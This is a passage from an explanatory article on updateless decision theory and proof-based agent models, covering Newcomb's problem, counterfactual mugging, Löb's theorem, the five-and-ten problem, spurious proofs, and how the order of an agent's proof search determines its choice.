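# Updateless decision theory and the order of proof search in its formal versions

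## What does updateless decision theory tell an agent to do?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. It tells the agent to pick the policy with the best consequences, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. The agent judges those consequences as it would have before observing anything. It also treats its choice as the output of its algorithm, wherever that algorithm runs or someone predicts it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed UDT in August 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, although according to the online *Timeline of decision theory* his post did not yet use the name.

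In most everyday decisions, UDT gives the same advice as older theories. Differences appear when something in the agent's surroundings contains a copy of the agent's algorithm or can predict what the algorithm will do. Since 2011, several researchers have formalized UDT as programs that search for mathematical proofs of what will follow if they take a given action. The order of the search can determine which action such a program takes, even though that order seems irrelevant to which action is best.

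### Newcomb's problem

Introductions to updateless decision theory usually start with Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor examined the agent earlier and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

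Causal decision theory, the standard theory among academic philosophers, ranks actions by what they cause. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so the agent's choice can't affect whether the million is there, and taking both boxes adds 1,000 dollars either way. If the predictor never errs, agents who reason this way get 1,000 dollars, while agents who take one box get a million. Even if the predictor is right only 75 percent of the time, taking one box is worth 750,000 dollars on average, against 251,000 for taking both.

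*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses a simpler case, a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs, to show what goes wrong with causal reasoning. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal reasoner assigns some probability p to the other program cooperating, calculates an expected payoff of 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, and so defects whatever p is. Its copy does the same, so both get 1. The arithmetic is correct, but it gives weight to an impossible case in which one deterministic program returns two different outputs for the same input.

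A predictor that runs the agent's program, or reasons about it, is related to the agent in much the same way as the copy is. So the agent needs to know what follows from its algorithm having a certain output, everywhere that output matters. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning and hold that defecting against a perfect copy is rational, as Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge.

### The two ideas that Dai joined

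In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) starts from the position of the algorithm making the decision. It has its own source code S and an input X, which holds all its memories and sense data, and it has to return some output Y. Dai asks what follows if S returns Y on input X rather than some other output Z. Most immediately, any program that calls S with input X will receive Y. Less directly, the choice of Y also determines the output of certain subroutines in other programs, such as one that is written quite differently from S but always agrees with it, or one that returns only the first bit of what S returns. This connection is logical and requires no signal between them. Dai treats the physical universe as one more program, with S somewhere inside it.

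The first idea is that a choice is a logical fact about an algorithm. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn reached it independently.

The other idea is that observations don't change the agent's probabilities. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives probability zero to every world in which it would not have seen what it saw, and rescales the rest. Dai's algorithm keeps its whole list of possible world-programs with their original weights, and uses the input only to work out where its output makes a difference. A program that never calls S on X, and doesn't otherwise depend on the answer, adds the same amount to every option, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

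Dai gives an example to show that an updateless algorithm can still learn in the ordinary way. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the algorithm must state the probability that the next ball is red, and it receives a logarithmic score for accuracy. The rule that scores best over all possible orders of drawing is to divide the number of red balls left by the total number left, which gives the same answer as Bayesian updating.

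Choosing by policy also had forerunners, and Soares and Fallenstein name the philosopher David Gauthier (1994) and Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004). They also give two blackmail cases that show why one idea isn't enough without the other. In one, a researcher who can predict an agent perfectly threatens to release a computer virus that will cost them both at least 150 million dollars unless the agent pays 100 million. The researcher releases the virus only when confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so an agent that updates on the release pays, which makes it a target. An agent whose policy is to refuse loses nothing, because the researcher never releases the virus.

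In that case even a causal reasoner chooses correctly if it compares policies instead of actions. But if the researcher predicts from an old copy of the agent's source code, a causal reasoner assumes it cannot affect the copy's behaviour, and pays even when it compares policies. An agent avoids this mistake by treating its choice as the output of an algorithm that the old copy shares.

### Counterfactual mugging

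The standard test of updatelessness comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), published a few months before the theory. Omega, a predictor that is honest and reliable beyond doubt, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for 100 dollars. On heads, it gives the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns all this after the coin has come up tails.

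| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average for the paying policy is ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950. An agent that updates looks only at the tails column, compares −100 with 0, and keeps its money. UDT compares the averages in the last column and pays. Nesov stipulated that the deal will never be repeated and that, even if physics contains many parallel worlds, the coin lands tails in nearly all of them. The agent therefore can't justify paying by appealing to future rounds or to many copies of itself that win the prize.

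Dai wrote the problem as a short program in which the agent starts with 100 dollars. Dai's version swaps heads and tails, but this description keeps Nesov's labelling. In one run the coin lands tails and the program calls S directly. In the other it lands heads and the program calls Omega's prediction routine, which inspects S. Each run has weight one half. Paying leaves balances of 0 and 10,100 dollars, while refusing leaves 100 in both runs, so the gap between the averages is again 4,950. For paying to come out ahead, Omega only has to predict well enough that paying raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point, since the 10,000-dollar prize is a hundred times the payment.

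According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an agent that follows causal decision theory refuses to pay here. So does an agent that follows the main rival theory, evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence for. Yet both agents would have agreed to the deal if someone had offered it before the toss, so each would like to bind its later self.

### From single actions to whole policies

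Dai's first version had a gap, which he repaired in February 2010. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out both versions as formulas. Let E stand for one complete way in which all the world-programs might run, and U(E) for how much the agent values it. In the original version, UDT1, the agent receives input X and scores each possible output Y:

value of Y on input X = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E), summed over all E

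M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs run as E says, if the algorithm returns Y on X. It comes from what Dai called a "mathematical intuition", a stand-in for some unspecified way of forming beliefs about logical consequences. The corrected version, UDT1.1, scores whole mappings f from inputs to outputs:

value of f = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), summed over all E

It finds the best mapping once, before looking at any input, and afterwards just returns whatever that mapping assigns to the input that arrives.

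Dai had assumed that the first procedure would lead to the second, because UDT1 already accounts for logical links between different instances of itself. He then found an apparent counterexample, as he recalls in a passage that a commenter quotes under *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*.

Choosing an output for one input at a time can give a worse result than choosing a whole mapping from inputs to outputs. Suppose one copy of an agent is in a red room and another is in a blue room, each with buttons 1 and 2. If both press 1 they earn 100 dollars, if both press 2 they earn 200, and if they press different buttons they earn nothing. The copies receive different inputs, so choosing the output for "red" doesn't determine the output for "blue". If each copy expects the other to press 1, its best reply is also 1, so they can end up with 100 dollars and neither can do better by switching alone. An agent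 that compares all four mappings from colours to buttons will choose to press 2 in both rooms and earn 200. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* describes this as a game between versions of one agent who all want the same thing, and such a game can still settle in a bad equilibrium.

The drawback of choosing among policies is that their number grows very quickly. Ten steps with two possible observations and two possible actions at each step give more than a thousand possible histories, and hence more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies. The basic proof-based models avoid this problem because their agent acts only once and observes nothing beforehand, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an action.

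### Why pay once the coin has lost?

The main objection is that the agent already knows the coin landed tails. Handing over 100 dollars won't change that, and there is no next round. Several commenters under *Counterfactual Mugging* say more or less this, and one asks more pointedly why an agent should decide by its old beliefs when it has newer and better ones.

The usual reply in the same discussion is to imagine the other branch, in which Omega appears and says that it would have paid out 10,000 dollars if it had not foreseen a refusal on tails. Anyone hearing this would wish to have been the kind of agent that pays when tails comes up. Soares and Fallenstein argue more generally that an agent that selects policies can behave as if it had updated whenever that is the best policy, but an agent that updates can't always behave as if it had selected a policy. The policy selector therefore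 does better wherever the two disagree.

"Better" here means better on average, as judged before the toss, and the objector doubts that standard. Once the coin has landed tails, an agent that refuses to pay is 100 dollars richer than one that pays. A variant of the problem removes this loss. Omega asks for 100 dollars whichever way the coin falls, and pays 10,000 if the agent would have paid had it fallen the other way. A causal reasoner that has updated on the result keeps its 100 dollars and receives nothing, while an agent that pays gains 9,900 dollars on either result. The variant supports updatelessness because the agent doesn't have to accept a loss for the sake of a branch that never happened, but it doesn't settle Nesov's original case, where paying does mean a loss on tails.

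A different worry is that someone could invent a predictor that rewards refusing Omega. Commenters under Nesov's post call it No-mega, and it gives 10,000 dollars to agents who would have refused. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying Omega is worth 4,950 × (1 − p) dollars on average and refusing is worth 10,000 × p, so paying is the better policy only while p is below about 0.33. This shows how much UDT's advice depends on the agent's starting beliefs, though it doesn't refute UDT.

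The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz disputes the standard itself in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which criticizes a close relative of UDT by Yudkowsky and Soares. In a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, he argues that an agent who sees the million should take both boxes, because this guarantees 1,000 dollars more. He grants that nearly all those who take one box get a million, while most of those who take both get 1,000, but he denies that this is evidence that one-boxing is rational.

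So the two sides agree about the payoffs but disagree about whether to evaluate the act given what the agent now knows or the pattern of behaviour it belongs to. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes avoiding the dispute by keeping the recommendations but justifying them as something like cooperation with one's past self instead of as a theory of rational choice. The case for updatelessness seems strongest as advice about what kind of agent to build, or to become, before Omega appears. Applying it to an agent that made no promise and already sees tails requires the further premise that acts should be judged by the same standard as policies. The proof-based models don't need that premise, at least in their basic form, because their agents have observed nothing to update on.

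### Who turned the theory into programs

Dai left the "mathematical intuition" as an open problem. Vladimir Slepnev gave the first models that replaced it with something definite, a search for proofs. Benja Fallenstein proposed a version with probabilities over logical statements, and proved when modal UDT, a proof-based version, chooses the best action. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) works out what a proof-based agent does when it knows the order of its own search. All of this work uses a few ideas from mathematical logic.

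### The logic behind the models

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. It has rules for zero, "the next number", addition, multiplication, and proof by induction. PA proves specific facts, such as 2 + 2 = 4, and general ones, such as 0 + n = n for every n.

PA can also express statements about programs, because numbers can encode both a program's text and the complete record of its run. "Program P stops and returns 7" then becomes a statement about numbers. If P does stop and return 7, PA can prove it by going through the run step by step. If a program never stops, PA may be unable to prove that it runs forever.

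The agents in these models reason about their own source code without circularity. A program can hold a template of its own text with a gap in it, and rebuild the full text by filling the gap with a copy of the template. Programmers call this quining. The English sentence 'Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"' works the same way, since anyone who follows it writes out the same instruction. Similarly, for any property of statements that PA can express, there is a statement that PA proves equivalent to the claim that the statement itself has that property.

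The box, □, is short for "it is provable in PA that". □(2 + 2 = 4) is true. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, so □⊥ says that PA proves a contradiction. The proofs in this field use three facts about the box:

1. If PA proves X, then PA also proves □X, since it can check the proof.
2. PA proves that if □(X → Y) and □X, then □Y.
3. PA proves that if □X, then □□X.

A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property. For example, if PA is consistent, then adding □⊥, the statement that PA proves a contradiction, as an axiom gives a system that is consistent but not sound. The new system is consistent because Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency, and so cannot refute □⊥. It is not sound because □⊥ is false. Benson-Tilsen relies on soundness whenever he moves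 from "PA proves that the agent takes this action" to "the agent takes this action".

In PA, "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so a false X implies anything. For example, "if 2 + 2 = 5, then the agent wins a million" is a theorem. Likewise, for an agent that never takes action 2, the statement "if the agent takes action 2, it gets 10" is true, and it would still be true with 0 or a million in place of 10. If PA can prove that the agent won't take action 2, it can prove all of these statements, so a valid proof can mislead an agent that searches for proofs.

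A program that searches for a proof runs forever if no proof exists. Many of the models therefore give the agent a provability oracle, an idealised device that correctly reports whether a given statement has a proof. For 2 + 2 = 5, the oracle immediately answers no, whereas a search would never end. Several authors call it a halting oracle, because a proof search is a program that halts exactly when a proof exists. No computer could contain such a device, but Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best choice, not a practical algorithm.

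The last tool is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If PA proves "if X is provable, then X", then PA proves X. PA therefore proves "if X is provable, then X" only for statements X that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because the implication seems like something PA should prove for every X.

For the proof, assume that PA proves □X → X. By the self-reference described above there is a statement L that PA proves equivalent to "□L → X", so that L amounts to "if I am provable, then X". PA can then prove each of these lines:

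1. □L → □(□L → X), from the definition of L, by the first and second facts.
2. □L → (□□L → □X), from line 1 by the second fact.
3. □L → □X, from line 2, because the third fact supplies □□L.
4. □L → X, from line 3 and the assumption.
5. L, because line 4 is just what L amounts to.
6. □L, from line 5 by the first fact.
7. X, from lines 4 and 6.

Gödel's result about consistency follows directly when X is ⊥. "If □⊥ then ⊥" means that PA is consistent, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would prove ⊥.

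Löb's theorem also has direct consequences for agents. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether PA proves "this program returns 1", then returns 1 if the answer is yes and 2 if it is no. The program returns 1, although either result may seem consistent at first, since a yes makes the statement true and a no makes it false. Because the program's code can be expressed in PA, PA proves that if "this program returns 1" is provable, then the program returns 1. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the program returns 1, so the oracle answers yes.

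## How does an agent choose by searching for proofs, and how can a valid proof mislead it?

An agent that treats its choice as the output of an algorithm has to work out what follows from that output. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) turned this task into a search for proofs. His agent looks for theorems of the form "if I do a, I get u", where a is an action and u a payoff, then takes the action with the highest payoff. Slepnev shares credit for the basic idea with Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging.

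The model has two programs, a universe U and an agent A. U calls A one or more times and returns a number, the agent's payoff. A returns an action. It has the source code of both programs and can query a provability oracle. Below, "A = 1" means "A returns 1", "U = 1,000" means "U returns 1,000", and → is the "if … then" of PA.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

Let action 1 be taking only the opaque box and action 2 taking both boxes. Newcomb's problem then becomes a short program:

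```
U:
    transparent = 1,000
    if A() = 1:  opaque = 1,000,000    (the predictor fills the box)
    otherwise:   opaque = 0
    if A() = 1:  return opaque         (the agent chooses)
    otherwise:   return transparent + opaque
```

U calls A twice, once to predict the choice and once to carry it out. The prediction can't be wrong, because both calls run the same program and get the same answer.

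For each action, the agent asks the oracle whether PA proves that the action leads to this payoff or that one, until the oracle says yes. Two theorems are there to find:

- A = 1 → U = 1,000,000
- A = 2 → U = 1,000

The agent can prove the payoff of each choice from the code of U, without examining the code of A. If A returns 1, the predictor puts the million in the opaque box and U returns it. If A returns 2, the opaque box stays empty and U returns only the 1,000 from the transparent one. The agent compares the two payoffs and takes one box. A causal reasoner varies the choice while holding the contents of the opaque box fixed, but no proof about this program can do that, because the choice and the contents both depend on what A returns.

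This assumes that the agent finds these two theorems and no others. If PA also proved "A = 1 → U = 42", the agent might find that first. Slepnev rules out such extra theorems by adding a preliminary step called the chicken rule. If the agent can prove that it will not take an action, it immediately takes that action. The agents in the rest of this section lack this step, so extra theorems can mislead them.

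A commenter under the post objected that a program consisting only of "return 1" also solves Newcomb's problem. It does, but it solves little else, whereas Slepnev's A works unchanged in many different universes. For example, it cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of A. A also works without being given the locations of its copies. If a programmer scrambles the code of U, and PA can prove the scrambled version equivalent to the original, A reaches the same decision.

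*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) compares proof search with the graphs that causal decision theorists often use, in which arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an action, they cut the arrows leading into it, set it to the value they want to test and trace the results forward. An updateless version would need a single point in the graph for the agent's algorithm, with arrows to every place where that algorithm matters. Someone would have to decide which physical processes run the algorithm, including those that run it in another programming language. An opponent who copies the agent 80 percent of the time and does the opposite otherwise is even harder to represent, because the graph has to separate the copied algorithm from the source of randomness. No one has a general rule for how a change in one algorithm's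 output should alter the outputs of others, either. A proof search doesn't need such a graph, because a proof of "A = 1 → U = 1,000,000" already accounts for every way in which A's output affects U.

### Two forms of the search

Slepnev's post leaves open the order in which the agent tests the possible payoffs. Later papers fix it, and they use two different procedures.

Benson-Tilsen's agent considers one action at a time. It goes down a list of possible outcomes for that action, asking the oracle about each, and records the first outcome that gets a yes. Once it has done this for every action, it takes the action with the highest recorded outcome. If several actions tie, it takes the highest-numbered one.

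Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that uses best-first search. It tests the best outcome for every action before moving to the next best. It takes the first action for which the oracle returns yes, then stops. If the oracle never returns yes, the agent takes the action that comes first alphabetically.

The conceivable payoffs in Newcomb's problem are 1,001,000, 1,000,000, 1,000 and 0. When neither agent finds a misleading proof, the two searches run as follows.

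| | Record and compare | Best-first search |
|---|---|---|
| Order of questions | All outcomes for one action, then all outcomes for the other | One outcome for both actions, then the next best |
| When the search ends | After one proof for each action | After the first proof |
| What the agent finds | 1,000,000 for one box, 1,000 for two | No proof of 1,001,000 for either action, then a proof of 1,000,000 for one box |
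| What it learns about taking two boxes | It pays 1,000 | It does not provably pay 1,001,000 |

Best-first search can therefore choose an action without working out the alternative's payoff. This also happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, where the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The agent finds no proof that either action yields 3, because the other program always makes the same choice. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates without working out the payoff for mutual defection.

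The order of testing would make no difference if PA proved only one outcome for each action. But suppose PA proves two, such as "A = 10 → U = 10" and "A = 10 → U = 0". U can't return both numbers, so PA also proves that the agent does not take action 10. PA can then prove "A = 10 → U = u" for every u, because a false statement implies anything. So if PA can prove an action's actual outcome, the oracle returns yes either for that outcome alone or for every outcome on the list. If it returns yes for every outcome, an agent that records and compares will record the one it tests first for that action.

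### The five-and-ten problem

In the five-and-ten problem, U returns 5 if the agent takes action 5, and 10 if it takes action 10. The problem involves no predictor and no copy of the agent. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe someone who cares only about money choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill.

Consider an agent that records an outcome for each action and then compares them, where the possible outcomes are 0, 5 and 10. It tests outcome 5 first for action 5 and outcome 0 first for action 10. Its source code specifies both orders, so PA can prove facts about them.

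Benson-Tilsen shows how such an agent can take the 5. Every line of the derivation below is a theorem of PA, and a star marks each of the two steps that go from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds that proof first".

1. **A = 5 → U = 5.** If the agent takes 5, it gets 5. This follows from the code of U.
2. **□(A = 5 → U = 5).** Line 1 is provable, as PA can confirm by checking the proof.
3. **★ The agent records outcome 5 for action 5.** It tests this outcome first, and the oracle says yes.
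4. **□(A = 5) → □(A = 5).** Suppose it is provable that the agent takes 5. This line is trivially true and serves only to introduce the supposition.
5. **□(A = 5) → □(A ≠ 10).** On that supposition, it is also provable that the agent does not take 10, since it takes only one action.
6. **□(A = 5) → □(A = 10 → U = 0).** It is then provable that if the agent takes 10, it gets 0, because a false statement implies anything.
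7. **★ □(A = 5) → the agent records outcome 0 for action 10.** It tests this outcome first, and on the supposition the oracle says yes.
8. **□(A = 5) → A = 5.** If it is provable that the agent takes 5, then the agent compares 5 with 0 and does take 5.
9. **A = 5.** The agent takes 5.

The last step applies Löb's theorem to line 8 and so removes the supposition made in line 4. PA is sound, so the agent does take the 5.

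The agent first checks whether PA proves "A = 5 → U = 5". The oracle returns yes, so the agent records 5 for that action. It then checks whether PA proves "A = 10 → U = 0". The oracle again returns yes, because PA proves that the agent takes 5. The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes 5. The oracle would also have returned yes for "A = 10 → U = 10", but the agent had already stopped checking action 10.

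The agent never relies on a false statement. Even "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0" is true, since the agent doesn't take 10. Demski and Garrabrant call a proof like this a spurious proof. It is a valid proof of "if I do a, I get u" that holds only because the agent provably does not do a. It is also self-fulfilling, since the agent doesn't take the 10 because the proof assigns that action a low payoff.

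### Where the derivation needs the search order

Lines 2 and 6 establish only that certain proofs exist. For lines 3 and 7, PA must also prove that the agent acts on those proofs and not on others. The agent has an oracle, so it can't overlook a proof of a statement it asks about. The only remaining question is which statement it asks about first.

At line 7, the supposition makes every outcome for action 10 provable, including the correct one. If the agent tested outcome 10 first, it would record 10, and line 8 would no longer follow. The derivation works because PA can prove that the agent tests outcome 0 first.

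Line 3 depends on the order in a less obvious way. If the agent tested outcome 0 first for action 5, PA would have to prove that the oracle answers no to "A = 5 → U = 0" before it could prove that the agent goes on to record 5. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so proving that even one statement is unprovable would prove PA's own consistency, which PA can't do. The derivation avoids this problem because the agent tests outcome 5 first, so PA only has to prove that the oracle answers yes.

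The same argument doesn't work for action 10. It would assume that the agent provably takes 10, derive that the agent does take 10, and then apply Löb's theorem. The derivation requires PA to show that the agent records outcome 10 for action 10, but this agent tests outcome 0 first, and PA can't show that the oracle rejects it. The argument for taking 10 needs an agent that tests outcome 10 first for action 10, whereas the argument for taking 5 needs one that starts with 0, so they can't both apply to the same agent. If they did, PA would prove that the agent takes 5 and that it takes 10, which is a contradiction.

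Benson-Tilsen concludes that this kind of self-knowledge seems dangerous, since an agent that knows the order of its search may reason wrongly about some of its actions. But the danger depends on the order. An agent that tests outcome 10 first for action 10 also knows its order, and it takes the 10. The next section covers a general rule for predicting the action from the order.

### Agents that compare and agents that don't

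Demski and Garrabrant describe a different agent that makes the same bad choice. It spends some time searching for a proof of a statement of the form "A = 5 → U = x and A = 10 → U = y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10 by default. If the search goes on long enough, the agent always takes the 5, even though one would expect it to find no such proof and take the 10.

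To see why, let P be the statement "A = 5 → U = 5 and A = 10 → U = 0". If P is provable, the agent will find a proof in which x is greater than y, either of P or of another such statement, and will take 5. The first half of P is then true because U = 5, and the second half is true because the agent doesn't take 10. So if P is provable, P is true. PA proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves P.

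Here the reasoning in PA doesn't depend on which proof comes first, because every proof with x greater than y leads to the same action. The design is asymmetric, since the agent needs a proof to take 5 but not to take 10. Demski and Garrabrant admit that this is a slight cheat. If the agent instead acted on whatever proof it found about the two payoffs, its choice would again depend on the order of the search. Looking for short proofs first would keep it from being misled in this simple universe, but spurious proofs can be short too.

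Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, traces the problem to comparing actions. An agent that compares must assign payoffs to actions it doesn't take, and PA may be able to prove anything about those actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had described an agent that avoids this by taking an action only after proving that if it takes that action, a fixed goal is achieved. When it acts, the "if" part of the theorem is true, so in a sound system the goal is achieved as well.

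Suppose the goal is a payoff of at least 7. To take the 5, the agent would need a proof of "A = 5 → U ≥ 7", but taking the 5 would make that theorem false, which can't happen in a sound system. The drawback is that someone has to set the goal beforehand. With a goal of at least 3, the same agent could take the 5 based on a valid proof.

Real agents seldom find the best possible action, let alone prove that it is best. Fallenstein gives a reason to think that the problem can remain even when an agent does not try to maximize utility. An agent might take a fallback action unless it can prove that another action yields more utility, but it still has to assign a value to the fallback. If the fallback is to take the 10, a proof of "A = 10 → U = 1" can lead the agent to take the 5, and the statement is then true because the agent has not taken the 10. Demski and Garrabrant's agent, which takes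 the 10 by default, has essentially this design.

### The implication and the counterfactual

To choose well, the agent needs the answer to a counterfactual question, such as what payoff would result if its algorithm returned 10. In the five-and-ten problem, that payoff is 10. But the agent searches for a proof of an implication, such as "A = 10 → U = 10". The true implication gives the same payoff as the counterfactual for the action the agent actually takes, but for any other action the implication is true whatever payoff it names, so it doesn't show what that action would bring. According to Benson-Tilsen, the truth of such a statement doesn't come from any relationship between U and agents that take that action.

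Soares and Fallenstein show that this gap can arise without Löb's theorem. They apply a best-first search to a different program, which always returns "Low". The actions High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that this program never returns Med, and hence that if it returns Med, the payoff is 3. If the search considers Med before High, it reports Med as the program's best action, although High has a higher payoff. The error comes entirely from a conditional whose antecedent is false, without any circular reasoning. The search does better when it analyses itself, for reasons that a later section explains.

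Soares and Fallenstein use the word "counterpossible" for a counterfactual whose "if" part is logically impossible. Since A is deterministic, every action it doesn't take is impossible in this sense. People can still reason about counterpossibles. For example, experts can describe how encryption on the internet would fail if P equalled NP, which would mean, roughly, that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Their description would still seem right if someone proved that P does not equal NP. But formally, no description is better than another, because a falsehood implies them all.

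Slepnev calls the misleading implications "silly" and the useful ones "serious", and says he can't state exactly what separates them. A commenter under his post suggested that an implication is silly if its shortest proof in PA is longer than a PA proof that its first part is false or that its second part is true. Slepnev replied that he could defeat this test by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. The commenter also proposed counting an implication as serious if one can prove it without knowing anything about A, as with the two theorems in Newcomb's problem. That would require a way to separate A from the rest of U, and the copies of A in U's code aren't labelled.

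In the five-and-ten problem, the payoff depends only on the action, so the agent could work out the payoff U would give if some other program that returns 10 took the agent's place. Benson-Tilsen grants that this method gives the correct payoffs. He doesn't use it because it works only after someone has marked the agent's place in U, and he wants to understand agents that can recognize copies of themselves by deduction.

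Demski and Garrabrant think this is also why the problem looks so easy from outside. An outsider can describe the universe with a gap where the agent goes and try different agents there, but an agent inside the universe can't see any gap. They admit that people have no trouble taking the $10. Someone who is certain of taking the $10 may believe that taking the $5 would mean something absurd, such as that they had gone blind, but they still take the $10. A formal agent can have an equally absurd belief about the $10 and take the $5, and further thought won't correct the belief because it is a theorem.

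## What does the agent do when it knows the order of its own search?

Slepnev rejected the idea of telling silly implications from serious ones by the length of their proofs. In a comment under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, he wrote that any proof that such an agent behaves correctly would have to rely on the exact order in which it goes through proofs, and that he and his colleagues had no idea how to discuss that formally. In August 2014 Benson-Tilsen found a setting simple enough to do so. In that setting, the agent's choice can be worked out from just two numbers for each action, the payoff it would really bring and the outcome the agent tests first.

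### The setting

The agent takes one of finitely many actions, numbered from 1 to n, and the universe U returns a payoff. Benson-Tilsen requires that the payoff depend only on the action, so any two agents that take the same action get the same payoff. Each action i then has a true outcome, uᵢ, which is the payoff U would return to any agent that took it. This holds even for actions that the agent never takes.

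He also requires that PA can prove these true outcomes, so "A = i → U = uᵢ" has to be a theorem for every action i. He calls a universe with this property transparent. Newcomb's problem and the five-and-ten problem are both transparent, since PA can derive the payoff of each action from the code of U.

The agent here records an outcome for each action, then compares them, choosing the higher-numbered action if there is a tie. Its source code contains a list of possible outcomes for each action, in a fixed order. The lists can differ between actions. They can also be infinitely long, because transparency guarantees that the search for each action ends by the time it reaches the true outcome.

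The agent knows its search order in the sense that PA can prove which outcome comes first on each list. Because the agent uses a provability oracle, reasoning in PA never requires estimating how long a search would take or which of two proofs is shorter.

### Only the first entry on each list matters

Suppose the list for some action begins 0, 20, 15, and the true outcome is 15. Then the agent can never record 20. By transparency, PA proves that the action leads to 15. If PA also proved that the action leads to 20, PA would rule the action out and so prove every outcome for it, including 0. The oracle would then have answered yes to the first question, and the agent would have recorded 0 and stopped.

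Benson-Tilsen's first lemma generalizes this. For every action i, the agent records either the true outcome uᵢ or the first-tested outcome fᵢ. If the two differ, it records fᵢ when PA proves that it doesn't take action i, and uᵢ otherwise. Rearranging the list after its first entry doesn't change what the agent does.

PA can prove this lemma too, for one action at a time. The proof of "A = i → U = uᵢ" is a finite text that PA can check, and the other steps use only the three facts about the box. PA often can't prove which of the two values the agent records, because it can never prove that the oracle returns no. But PA can prove that there are only two candidates, and often both lead to the same choice.

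### Safe actions

A value v for action k outranks a value w for action i if v is greater than w, or if the two values are equal and k is greater than i. This rule breaks ties, so for any two actions, the value of one always outranks the value of the other. The agent takes the action whose recorded value outranks all the others.

Benson-Tilsen's theorem uses three definitions:

- Action k is above action i if uₖ outranks uᵢ. Otherwise it is below action i.
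- Action k dominates action i if uₖ and fₖ both outrank fᵢ.
- Action k is safe if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it. The first half of this condition makes it safe from above, and the second half makes it safe from below.

The first definition ranks actions by their actual utility, so the top-ranked action is the best one, or the highest-numbered one if several tie for best. The second definition describes when a spurious proof can rule an action out. If k dominates i, the value the agent records for k outranks fᵢ, whichever of the two candidates that value is. So if the agent records fᵢ for action i, it won't take action i.

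For example, suppose action 1 pays 5 and action 2 pays 10, and the agent tests outcome 5 first for action 1 and outcome 0 first for action 2. This is the five-and-ten problem with the search order that led the agent to take the 5. Action 2 is above action 1, because 10 outranks 5. But u₁ and f₁ are both 5, which outranks f₂ at 0, so action 1 dominates action 2, and action 2 is not safe from below. Action 1 is safe, since it dominates the only action above it and has none below it.

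### Why the agent never takes an unsafe action

Benson-Tilsen's second lemma is that if the agent takes action k, then k is safe. To prove it, he supposes that the agent takes an unsafe action k and shows that PA would then prove "A ≠ k". Since PA is sound, the agent would not take k, which contradicts the supposition.

An action can be unsafe in two ways. Suppose first that k is not safe from below, so that some action i below k dominates it. PA can then prove each of these lines:

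1. □(A ≠ k) → the agent records fₖ for action k. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take k, it also proves every implication that begins with "A = k", and the agent asks about fₖ first.
2. The agent records a value for action i that outranks fₖ. By the first lemma this value is either uᵢ or fᵢ, and both outrank fₖ because i dominates k.
3. □(A ≠ k) → A ≠ k. By lines 1 and 2, the value for action i outranks the value for action k, so the agent doesn't take k.
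4. A ≠ k. This follows from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

Line 1 uses the known search order, because PA has to prove that fₖ comes first. Line 2 works because PA can prove the first lemma, even though PA may be unable to prove which value the agent records. The argument never uses i < k, so it also shows that the agent never takes an action that any other action dominates.

Now suppose that k is not safe from above, meaning that there is some action i such that uᵢ outranks uₖ and k does not dominate i. This case is harder because the definitions alone don't guarantee that the agent records a low value for k or a high one for i. Benson-Tilsen gets the missing information by supposing that the agent takes k.

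Since the agent takes k and PA is sound, the agent must have recorded the true outcome uₖ for k. Recording any other outcome would require a proof of a false statement. If the agent had also recorded the true outcome for action i, it would have preferred i to k. So it recorded fᵢ for i, and uₖ outranks fᵢ. But k doesn't dominate i, so fₖ can't also outrank fᵢ, and therefore fᵢ outranks fₖ.

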